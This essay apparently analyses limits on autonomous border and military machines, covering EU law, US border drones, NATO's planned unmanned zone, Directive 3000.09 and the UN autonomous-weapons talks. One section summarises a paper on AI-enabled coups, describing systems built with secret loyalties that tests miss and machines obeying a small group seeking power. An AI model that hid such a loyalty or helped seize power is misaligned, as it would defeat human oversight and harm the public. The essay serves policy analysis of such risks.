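The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, the rules still cover a military system that police later use, even temporarily, and a system sold for both military and police use. A European government that flew an army's AI-equipped drone over a demonstration for the police could not rely on the exclusion. But a government that handed a stretch of border to its army, as the United States did, might argue that the cameras there now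 served only defence. A court could reject that argument if the cameras were still used mainly to catch migrants.

Border agencies register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. This would make a change of use hardest for outsiders to notice at the agencies with the most power over the people they watch. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law may waive this for border control and policing.

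### When one official can lift every limit

In all these American cases, a government needed people to carry out its decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if machines could replace them. Someone who tries to seize power today depends on soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. If machines did that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize power without the cooperation of so many others.

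The paper describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could insist on AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The automated force would not have to replace a whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when other units did not intervene.

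A geofence does not protect against someone authorised to change it. If software confined 500 armed patrol robots to within 5 kilometres of a border, a single official could load a new boundary, and the robots, moving at 5 metres a second, would reach a capital 100 kilometres away in under six hours. The geofence would still stop a faulty robot or a junior officer without permission to change it, but the paper describes a different danger.

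Hardware limits work better because an order cannot remove them. If the robots had two-hour batteries, they could travel 36 kilometres before needing people to recharge them, and those people could refuse. A sentry gun bolted to a border post cannot threaten a distant parliament. An unarmed tower cannot shoot anyone, but a network of towers could help a government find and follow its opponents.

Today's border machines are far from replacing people. CBP still needs agents, and it cannot find enough specialists to watch its cameras. But the staff shortage is also a reason to automate further. The military-zone prosecutions show how pressure from superiors can make it harder for people to refuse. The attorney general had warned prosecutors that they could face discipline or dismissal for declining to advance the administration's priorities. Some resigned, and one prosecutor told a judge that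 her office had "not been allowed to do anything but move forward".

Even so, people in that system slowed it down. A prosecutor admitted in court that he could not prove what the judge required, former colleagues spoke to reporters, and judges whom the attorney general could not fire threw out the charges. Software that filed charges on command would have provided no such checks beyond those its designers had built in.

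Davidson and colleagues suggest building limits into AI systems by making them follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This is difficult in the same way as making a guard machine recognise combatants, because no sensor measures whether an order is lawful. They also propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to take power. These two rules are easier to check because an auditor can count machines and the people who command them.

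### The case for flexible use

Governments have good reasons not to tie each machine to a single task. palabra reports that authorities borrow border drones to monitor forest fires and watch over the Super Bowl. A thermal camera that finds smugglers can also find a lost hiker, and buying a separate drone for each purpose would waste public money. DHS says aerial video makes officers safer by showing them what is ahead. TWZ notes that crewed aircraft do the same work over American cities every day, so a ban on drones alone might only replace them with planes.

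Threats also change faster than legislation. Officials told Congress that they detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. Cartels use drones to carry drugs and watch agents. A border force that had to wait months for permission to respond could do little to counter such threats.

This is a strong argument for letting the owner change a machine's task quickly, but a much weaker one for letting the owner do so alone or without disclosing the change. An hour's delay would matter little for a drone sent to a protest that everyone knew about the day before. The El Paso laser was one of the urgent cases, but a second opinion from the FAA might have been most valuable there.

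### Who should be able to change a limit

One remedy is to make several parties approve any change that widens a limit. A guard like NASA's Safeguard could enforce this within the machine by rejecting any boundary file that lacks digital signatures from separate institutions. Suppose that each of three keyholders, judging independently, would approve 20% of improper changes and block 5% of justified ones.

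| Who must agree | Improper changes approved | Justified changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14% |

Requiring all three keyholders to approve a change protects far better against abuse but blocks about one good change in seven. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise for a drone that only watches, while an armed machine might justify requiring all three. These figures hold only if the keyholders decide independently. If one official can dismiss all three and they do what he wants, improper changes pass at least as often as with one keyholder. At least some of the keys should therefore belong to people outside his control, such as judges or officers of the legislature.

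A shared key would have helped at El Paso, where the FAA's objection had no effect on the laser. But a keyholder could block an urgent defence, or an enemy could kill the keyholders. Letting any one keyholder tighten a limit immediately, and requiring agreement only to loosen it, would partly address these risks. The owner also physically holds the machine and could replace the guard. Doing so on hundreds of machines would take technicians and time, however, so the owner would again need some of the people whom automation had removed.

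Logs help others find out what a machine's owner did, and they are most useful when the owner does not control them. The public learned about the Los Angeles flights because 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles* and amateur trackers used flight data and air traffic recordings, which CBP could not withhold. Small drones are harder to trace. When some appeared over protesters in Minnesota in 2026, city and state police said the drones were not theirs and DHS refused to comment, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Somebody also needs to inspect official records. POGO reports that the DHS inspector general found CBP's safeguards for drone images inadequate almost three years after the department itself had warned of the problem.

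Internal inspectors can answer narrower questions. After National Guard planes flew over protests in 2020, the Air Force's inspector general found that the planes had gathered information on crowds and fires but had not monitored individuals, as Associated Press' *Pentagon* (2020) reports. But the defence secretary had ordered that inquiry, and a secretary who wanted to misuse the planes would be unlikely to order one.

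Courts are more independent, but someone has to bring them a case. A migrant charged with trespass has a lawyer and a hearing, while a protester may never know that a drone filmed her. Forty days is also far too slow to stop armed robots that could reach a capital in six hours. A court is useful against that danger mainly if it already holds one of the keys.

Legislatures can forbid a use outright or withhold money, but they will not restrain an executive they agree with. Representative Jimmy Gómez introduced a bill in July 2025 to keep military-type drones away from demonstrations, but it was still in committee when palabra described it. The executive also has considerable room to redirect money. The Pentagon moved $1.74 billion in the 2025 budget to border operations from other purposes, mostly building upkeep. Officials told GAO that they had consulted Congress and that the usual procedures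 for moving funds did not yet apply. Congress later provided another $1 billion. Two months before the second Texas shooting, it had also given more police forces the power to take down drones, on condition that they were properly trained.

An expiry date would require the agency that owns a drone to justify extending its loan. The agency could lend the drone immediately in an emergency, but the permission would lapse after 72 hours unless an outside body renewed it. The 90-minute Minneapolis flight would have needed no renewal. In Los Angeles, the permission would have expired while the Predators were still flying, and DHS would have had to explain to the outside body why they should stay.

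## NATO's planned unmanned zone on its eastern border

On NATO's eastern border, a sensor in one country may soon trigger a weapon in another, whereas the machines on the American border belong to a single government that can change their tasks on its own.

The US Army in Europe and NATO's land command are developing the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), a plan for a strip along the borders with Russia and Belarus where an invader would meet armed machines before meeting soldiers. The plan draws on the drone zone in Ukraine. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the planning, described three layers to Manea (2026, *CSDS-SWJ Strategy Debriefs • 12/2026*). Sensors on the ground and in the air would find and track Russian forces, cheap attack drones would disrupt them, and long-range rockets and drones would destroy any remaining forces.

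TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* puts the border's length at 3,500 kilometres. The armed machines would include drones and semi-autonomous combat vehicles, with a "hot zone" for conventional fighting behind them, according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). Leaked documents described in Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială* also list remote-controlled machine-gun turrets, much like the sentry guns in Korea and Gaza. Depots near the border would hold ammunition to rearm the zone.

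### What exists so far

Brigadier General Thomas Lowin of NATO's land command said in January 2026 that the alliance wanted to have the zone by the end of 2027 if possible (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026, *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus*). By December, the goal for 2027 had narrowed to an initial ability to counter drones, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026). That would leave the ground robots and long-range strikes for later. *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* (myportal.gr) reports that the first phase covers eight countries from Finland to Bulgaria.

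NATO and its members have tried out parts of the plan in five countries.

| Place and date | What they tried |
|---|---|
| Lithuania, September 2025 | German troops used ground robots and counter-drone equipment |
| Poland, October 2025 | A Polish corps joined four others in the exercise Avenger Triad |
| Finland, December 2025 | Engineers tested data links, software to support decisions, and operation in extreme conditions |
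| Latvia, May 2026 | A Latvian brigade used ground robots, and troops linked sensors to weapons within the country |
| Romania, November 2026 | A small team combined three makers' radars into one national air picture |

The dates and tasks in Lithuania and Latvia come from Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (2026), and the details for Finland come from NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Forging Strength through Unity* (2025). Poland's part is the least documented. Military Times' *How the US Army NATO are creating a new eastern flank deterrence* (2025) says Avenger Triad would bring the plan closer to reality, and the Slovak news agency SITA mentions later tests in Poland without describing them.

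None of these tests is known to have joined one country's sensor to another's weapon. Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command told Rozouvan that he hoped to run the first such test by the end of 2026 (*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). In May the shared data network, or "backbone", was still being designed and developed. Britain has since led an event that showed how to pass data quickly between national systems, according to UA.News' *NATO develops eastern flank target-engagement data network*, which does not mention any weapon.

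The Romanian trial is the best evidence that the network can grow quickly. The team connected the radars to the network in four days without modifying them. One of them, the AN/TPQ-53, is designed to locate enemy artillery, and its data could now help to counter drones. This flexibility is useful in a war, but it also makes function creep easier, because giving an old sensor a new task may take only a few days of software work.

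Poland and Romania already use MEROPS, an American counter-drone system that sends small drones to destroy larger ones. Romania added it to its air defences in June 2026, according to Gândul's *Comandantul Armatei SUA în Europa laudă Armata Română pentru o performanță*. The article gives prices of about $15,000 for an interceptor and $35,000 for a Shahed, the attack drone Russia uses against Ukraine. NATO has also opened an online marketplace for counter-drone equipment, with 16 contracts signed, according to Mediafax's *NATO lansează o platformă online pentru achiziția de echipamente antidrone*.

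Rosenberg thinks the main obstacle is that factories cannot yet build enough cheap machines or replace them fast enough. The European Union has similar trouble with its own programmes. Only one in three of its counter-drone systems was on track, according to a leaked report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

### Three assurances from a general

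In his January interview, Lowin said that a human would always make the final decision to use a weapon, that the equipment would switch on only under an imminent threat, and that nobody planned to resettle residents en masse. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, which summarises the interview, adds that carrying out the plan is up to the member states. A general at NATO's land command cannot bind national armies in an interview, so his assurances remain statements until governments turn them into orders or engineers build them into the machines.

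Engineers could enforce human authorisation fairly easily by building weapons that stay locked until an operator enters a code. But officials do not all describe the human's role the same way. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data network, told reporters that humans would decide what a drone does without necessarily flying it, since "we don't have a million pilots". Deciding what a drone does could mean approving each target, or it could mean sending the drone to attack whatever it finds in a search area, as Ukrainian troops reportedly did near Bakhmut. In the second case, nobody would choose the individual targets.

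Gent told Defense News that one hurdle was NATO nations' differing permissions for autonomous sensors to fire weapons. Rosenberg also lists "autonomy authorities", meaning permission for machines to act on their own, among the gaps still to close. A requirement that a person approve every shot is therefore not yet settled policy for the whole zone.

The number of targets need not rule out human approval of each one. If sensors in one sector detected 600 targets an hour and each took thirty seconds to approve, five operators working without a break could keep up. If the same 600 appeared within five minutes, the sector would need sixty operators. Commanders could handle such a peak by adding operators or by letting the machines fire on their own for a few minutes, though mistakes would be hardest to notice then.

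Lowin's second assurance limits when the zone can be activated. It cannot apply to the sensors, which have to run in peacetime to give any warning. It also doesn't cover every weapon, since Romania already uses MEROPS against drones that cross its border. For the rest of the zone, someone has to judge when a threat is imminent. Rosenberg points out that Russia assembled 150,000 to 190,000 soldiers around Ukraine in 2022 under the guise of exercises. A government that waited for certainty might switch the zone on too late, but reacting to every exercise would mean switching it on often. Lowin did not say who would give the order, or when the equipment would have to switch off again. A lock that opened only with a code from the national government, and closed again after a few days, would make this assurance a technical limit.

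The promise not to resettle people restricts governments rather than machines. Residents welcome it, but armies usually make such zones safer by emptying them, and the promise rules that out. Many protected persons would stay within the machines' reach until they left on their own or a government evacuated them.

Lowin's assurances also omit two important limits. NATO has not fixed the depth of the zone, which Gent says varies with the terrain, and officials have not published a target profile for its weapons. The border is not a firm limit either. Brigadier General Jamie Murray of the Estonian Division told Defense News that the killing zone could conceivably lie on the Russian side, because Estonia wants no Russian soldiers on its territory.

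### When one country's sensor triggers another's weapon

Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, wants "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). Each ally would still own and control its own data, according to Digi24's *Soluția de apărare a României care l-a impresionat pe șeful armatei SUA*.

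Rosenberg says one country could detect a threat and pass the information to a second, which could then engage it. The second country would still decide whether to fire. Gent says the sensors should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries", where effectors are weapons or jammers. This leaves the second country that decision only if "trigger" means alerting an operator rather than firing the weapon. The order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" in Iraq was ambiguous in the same way.

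Suppose country A requires a person to approve every shot, while country B lets its guns fire automatically at drones. If B's sensor finds a drone and A's gun is closest, A's operator still has to approve the shot. But if A's sensor finds the drone and B's gun is closest, the gun may fire without anyone's approval, and A would have supplied the data for a shot that its own rules forbid.

A could attach a condition to its data so that B's software would not fire automatically based on that data. This technical limit would be simple to write, but it would work only as long as B's software enforced it, and A would have to inspect that software or trust its ally. The limit would also be hard to apply once B had merged A's data with its own into a single track, which is the purpose of a shared air picture.

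The allies could instead apply the stricter country's rule to every shared target. That would protect national limits but slow the whole network to suit its most cautious member. Applying the firing country's rule would be faster and would fit the law reasonably well, since a state is responsible for its own forces. Either arrangement would be better than leaving the decision to the officers on duty.

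### One drone and three countries

Suppose a drone enters Latvia from Belarus in peacetime, flying at an altitude of 300 metres and a speed of 50 metres a second, about as fast as a Shahed. It would cross 12 kilometres of Latvia in four minutes before reaching Lithuania.

Norrie warns that isolated radars can miss low-flying drones, which is a good reason to link several kinds of sensor. When a microphone in Latvia picks up a drone's engine, computers must process the raw sound, the network must pass the result to the neighbouring country, and somebody must prepare a response, according to Gent's account to Rozouvan. The drone travels three kilometres in each minute this takes.

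Someone also has to work out whether the drone is a Russian weapon, a decoy, or a stray Ukrainian drone. In May 2026 Defense News reported that a Ukrainian drone had struck an empty fuel depot in the Baltics, which led to a senior official's resignation in Latvia. The facts can be hard to establish even afterwards. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, officials counted as many as 21, had not recovered all of them, and thought some might have crossed the border several times, according to The Free Press Journal's *NATO Announces Defensive Initiative 'Eastern Sentry'*.

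Latvia and Lithuania each decide whether to fire over their own territory, but the nearest weapon may belong to neither country. *NATO launches 'Eastern Sentry' to bolster eastern flank after Russian drone incursion* (Gray, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark, France and Germany assigned fighter jets to NATO's new Eastern Sentry mission after the Russian drone incursion into Poland. A Danish pilot might therefore fire over Lithuania at a target that a Latvian sensor had found. All three governments would need to agree on the rules beforehand, because four minutes is too short to negotiate them.

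Gent pointed out that the wreckage has to land somewhere. Ignoring air resistance, it would land about 390 metres beyond the point where the drone was hit. If Latvia shot the drone down within that distance of the border, the wreckage would land in Lithuania, perhaps with an unexploded warhead. A drone with intact wings and a dead engine could glide much farther.

A computer can help here, because predicting where wreckage will fall is far easier than judging who sent the drone. It could block any shot whose wreckage would probably land on houses. Waiting ten seconds would move the point of impact 500 metres, which may be enough to reach a forest. But if the drone was heading for a town, the crew might have to accept debris in a village to prevent an explosion in the town.

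Suppose Lithuania fires at a light aircraft that Latvian software has misclassified as a drone. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own forces do, but it is responsible for helping another state only if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful. Lithuania would therefore probably bear most of the legal responsibility, even though the original mistake was Latvia's. That would give Lithuania a strong reason to check the target with its own sensors before firing, which would lose some of the time the network was meant to save.

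National control of data would also complicate the inquiry. Investigators would need Latvian records of what the sensor had detected and Lithuanian records of what the operator saw, and either government might refuse to release them. An agreement signed in advance could require both countries to preserve and share their records after any shot and specify who compensates the victims. In their published remarks, Gent, Rosenberg and Norrie explain how target data would be transmitted but don't say who would be responsible for an error.

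Großwald's *EDA's European Vigilant Shield Rehearses What Follows a Downed Weaponised Drone* (2026) describes a tabletop exercise in which the European Defence Agency, an EU body, rehearsed making a downed drone's wreckage safe and preserving evidence of who sent the drone. The field trial is due in 2028, after NATO's target date for the zone.

Romania already faces such decisions often. It recorded 39 drone incursions in the first eleven months of 2026, up from nine in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comandantul trupelor americane din Europa laudă România și o dă ca exemplu*.

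### The case for deterrence

The planners mainly fear a quick land grab. Rosenberg expects that Russia would try to seize territory before the allies could agree on a response, and then use nuclear threats to keep it. He thinks Russia could be strong enough to try within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending. NATO used to rely largely on threatening to punish an attack afterwards, but the war in Ukraine has shown how hard it is to take land back. A zone that stops the first attack would make such an attempt less attractive to Russia.

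Machines suit this task because they can stay at the border all year and NATO can replace them more easily than soldiers. Rosenberg wants them to wear down the attackers until the numbers are more even, so that NATO's troops can manoeuvre. Ditches and other obstacles, perhaps including the landmines that five of these countries can now lay again, would slow the attackers and give the machines more time.

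This argument supports having many cheap sensors and weapons more strongly than it supports letting them fire on their own. According to Antena 3, a US Army spokesman said the initiative would give commanders more time. If so, a person could use some of that time to check the target. Norrie emphasises speed, saying that artificial intelligence has cut targeting work from days or weeks to minutes. Both benefits are possible, but if an army uses all the time it saves to fire sooner, its operators will have no more time than before.

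The zone can deter an attack only if it would survive the opening strikes. Hamas disabled Israel's gun towers early on 7 October 2023, and Russia has far better means than Hamas of jamming and bombing a fixed defence. The network's designers want other parts to take over when one fails. Exercises can test whether that works, but not whether the zone would deter Russia.

### Escalation, false alarms and people who live there

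A defence that can strike early may look like preparation for an attack. According to Augen geradeaus!'s *Dokumentation* (2025), General Christopher Donahue, then commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, said when presenting the plan in July 2025 that NATO could quickly neutralise Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Stanciuc (2026), in *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank*, describes the goal as hitting a Russian attack before it moves, whereas Murray describes striking back once deterrence has failed. Russian commanders cannot know which description would apply in a crisis. If they saw the zone switch on during one of their exercises, they might decide to fire first.

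Limiting the weapons to NATO's own side until an attack began would reduce this danger, and software can enforce such a boundary. The limit would also weaken the deterrent, because Russian troops could gather just across the line without coming under fire. Estonia, which has little land to give up, would probably object.

The size of the network makes errors more frequent. If 5,000 sensors each gave one false alarm every hundred days, the network would produce 50 a day, far more than the number of real incursions. If a second sensor had to confirm each alarm, and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, the network would produce one every two days. The improvement would be smaller if the same flock of geese fooled both sensors. Sharing data helps allies catch each other's mistakes, but it can also put one false track on the screens of eight countries, where it may look like independent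 confirmation.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sets out a moral objection to autonomous weapons in general, which is that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions treats people, including enemy soldiers, as objects. The objection makes an exception for self-defence. That exception could cover machines that shoot down drones, but if it covered every weapon used in a defensive war, the objection would rule out little.

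A more immediate concern for residents is whether they could leave in time. A strip 15 kilometres deep along the whole 3,500 kilometres would cover 52,500 square kilometres. If an average of ten people lived in each square kilometre, a figure invented for illustration, the strip would hold 525,000 people. They are not spread evenly, and Narva, an Estonian city of about 50,000, lies directly on the Russian border. If the zone were activated only when an attack was imminent, residents might have a day or less to leave, on roads the weapons monitored.

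Governments could keep the armed machines in each district locked until local officials confirmed that the residents had left. This would tie Lowin's assurance about activation to his promise about resettlement, and the officials could enforce it by holding the unlocking code. But a commander facing an invasion would want a way to override the lock, and some residents would refuse to leave, as some have in Ukraine.

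## Limits written into US policy and the United Nations talks

General Lowin's assurances about the NATO zone will bind soldiers only if governments turn them into orders. The United States already has such an order for its own forces, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to everyone in the department who designs, tests, buys or uses an autonomous weapon, but it does not cover mines, unguided munitions or unarmed machines.

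### Stop or ask the operator

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before it continues. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version limited only the time, and that the department had earlier promised to "ensure" such behaviour, which was a stricter requirement. The softer wording is arguably more honest, because no test programme can cover everything. Testing had missed the fault that F-22 pilots encountered at the date line.

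If a commander gives a munition half an hour to search a valley, it may not continue past that time without an operator's approval, even if it has found no target. If jamming has cut its link, it cannot receive that approval and must stop. The rule therefore covers machines that exceed their limits on time or area, and a timer and a geofencing system like NASA's Safeguard could enforce it.

But the directive sets no maximum for the time or the area. A munition that searched a city for a week would comply with this rule if its commander had intended that. In the bound on wrongful engagements, the rule limits r and T to what the commander chose but does not lower them. The commander must still obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does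 not require anyone to approve each engagement.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces may use it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the first review. They check that the design follows the stop-or-ask rule and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that there is a test plan that includes enemy countermeasures. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials then examine test results, training and legal advice, and whether somebody will watch for changes in use or surroundings that could make the weapon fail.

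The directive deals with function creep more directly than the rules for border drones and towers do. An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. An army that had bought the border tower to stop armoured vehicles in an empty strip could not move it to a town without new reviews. However, the department itself decides whether a change is substantial, which weakens this rule. The reviewers all work in that department, so they are less independent than the three keyholders who might guard a boundary file.

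The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. The stop-or-ask rule is in a separate paragraph and still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials would not have checked that the weapon follows it.

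### The exemption for supervised defences

The largest exemption covers weapons that protect people from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. A weapon qualifies if an operator supervises it, it attacks only equipment ("materiel"), and it defends an installation, ship or vehicle with people in it. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These weapons skip the senior reviews but still need the department's ordinary testing and approval. Officials should document why the exemption applies.

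The directive's exemption combines limits on the task and the type of target with human supervision. It suits a Phalanx gun and would exclude a Super aEgis II that fired automatically at people. The Patriot case shows its weakness, because an aircraft is equipment even with people aboard, and the exemption depends on what the department intends a weapon to attack, not on what the system mistakes for a target. The directive also defines supervision as the ability to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute at most.

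The protected place can be larger than "static defense of installations" suggests. The weapon may be elsewhere and rely on a network, much as NATO plans for its eastern border. A supervised gun that defended troops against drones in the military zones on the Mexican border might qualify for the exemption, but one that shot at migrants would not. The directive applies only to the defence department, so it would not cover an autonomous weapon that CBP bought for itself.

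A supplier can also try to limit a weapon's use by contract. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the defence department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The department cannot change a contract alone, as it can a directive. However, a company may not see how an army uses its software, and its main sanction is to stop supplying, after which the army can buy from a competitor. Critics could also reasonably object to a company setting military policy. A government can avoid that objection by writing the limits into its own equipment orders. The Stockholm institute SIPRI made a related case in a briefing at the March 2026 talks, which treated procurement as the stage at which armies settle how people and machines will work together, according to the programme published by UNODA,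 the UN's disarmament office.

### The December 2025 draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose mine protocol is a precedent for treaty rules on fences and timers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. An expert group spent three years on a possible text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), collected wording that had provisional support.

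The draft banned any use of these weapons when nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. For other weapons it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should secure through several measures, including these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake on its own
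- no significant change to a weapon's mission parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission
- timely deactivation by a person, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The second measure alone could affect every variable in the bound on wrongful engagements, since it covers r, T, N and, through the type of target, q. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) shows that the group had already agreed that states should limit target types, duration and scope. The draft gave no figures, whereas the mine protocol specifies how many mines may still work after 120 days. Without figures, a state that allowed a weapon 10,000 engagements in a year would still have limited both the number and the duration.

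The measure on mission parameters was meant for a machine that redraws its own boundary, so it would not have stopped an official from redrawing it. The word "significantly" also left room for gradual change. If a drone widened its search area by 5 per cent each time it found nothing, no single step would look significant, but the area would have doubled after fifteen steps. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later chose the word "material" because he found terms such as "substantially" ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" does not set a numerical limit either, and an engineer would need one.

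The deactivation measure offered a choice of how to comply, so a drone that nobody could recall, like those in Kokhanovskyy's account, could have met it by disabling itself after a set time. That would have limited how long the drone could attack people, but nobody could have stopped it after seeing a mistake.

### What the Red Cross wanted to add

By August 2026, the new draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC objected to this change in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The December draft had used the phrase "military objects", which the ICRC cites as an earlier form of the same restriction.

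The difference matters because many objects are lawful targets only for a time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying passengers again when the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a weapon that attacks only tanks is less likely to hit a target that has become a civilian object since launch. The restriction would also rule out letting software select propane tanks at a petrol station as targets, as apparently happened in Zaporizhzhia, even if soldiers had been filling up there.

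The ICRC proposed restoring this restriction and adding a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. Together, the two proposals would allow the Harpy and the Phalanx but prohibit a sentry gun in automatic mode and drones that attack any soldier in a search area.

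Under the ban, armies could not send autonomous weapons against infantry on foot if jamming cut every communications link, although they could still use target lock. The ban would also leave people inside a tank or an aircraft exposed to misclassification. Its strength is that it does not require software to recognise surrender.

### What the report of September 2026 kept and lost

The last week of talks produced several cuts. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that restricted making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty-like and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening.

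A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still commenting on a measure about mission parameters on 4 September, hours before the adoption. Türkiye understood the measure to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised. Self-protection can be a broad category, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves.

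The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, notes that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict.

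At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France described further gaps: limits on systems changing their own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified systems, technical details of testing, and practical accountability. If France was right, the measure on mission parameters was removed in the final hours. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

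The lack of a rule on modified systems is odd, because US Directive 3000.09 requires a new review when a weapon changes substantially. The American delegate said only that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

The report kept a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the application of humanitarian law, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with it, and the need for human control and judgement. Delegates' accounts are less precise about the practical measures, including limits on target type, duration, area and number. Italy said the report contained measures that put human control into practice, while Panama regretted that it lacked guidance on how to apply that control. They could both be right if only some of the measures were kept.

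Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its designer's purpose. On that reading, a Super aEgis II would count even with its automatic mode switched off. He also explained that a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as tanks, is autonomous even if a person chose the category. Kokhanovskyy's drones would therefore count, but a drone that someone had locked on to one vehicle would not.

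### Why border policing falls outside the text

The law of armed conflict applies only where there is an armed conflict, so a text based on it gives little protection to a migrant or a smuggler on a peaceful border. The December draft had stated that humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, whether between states or within one. When presenting the adopted report, the chair referred to the law "applicable in armed conflict". The text could therefore cover a sentry gun in Korea during an invasion but not when there is no fighting. The EU's AI Act has roughly the opposite gap, since it covers border control but excludes purely military systems.

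Panama argued during the talks that other law, including human rights law, also matters in armed conflict, according to another United Nations transcript. If its argument had succeeded, the text would have protected more people in wars but still would not have regulated border police.

The ICRC's proposed ban could indirectly help at borders. The ICRC warns that armies' anti-personnel weapons may end up in law enforcement, where their use would probably break human rights law. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office has a similar worry about armed groups and criminals. If nobody developed such weapons for war, border forces would have none to adopt. This is a good reason to regulate development as well as use, and it makes the removal of development from the September text more serious for border residents than it might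 seem.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate refers to developing an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions by itself.

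Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle anything the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

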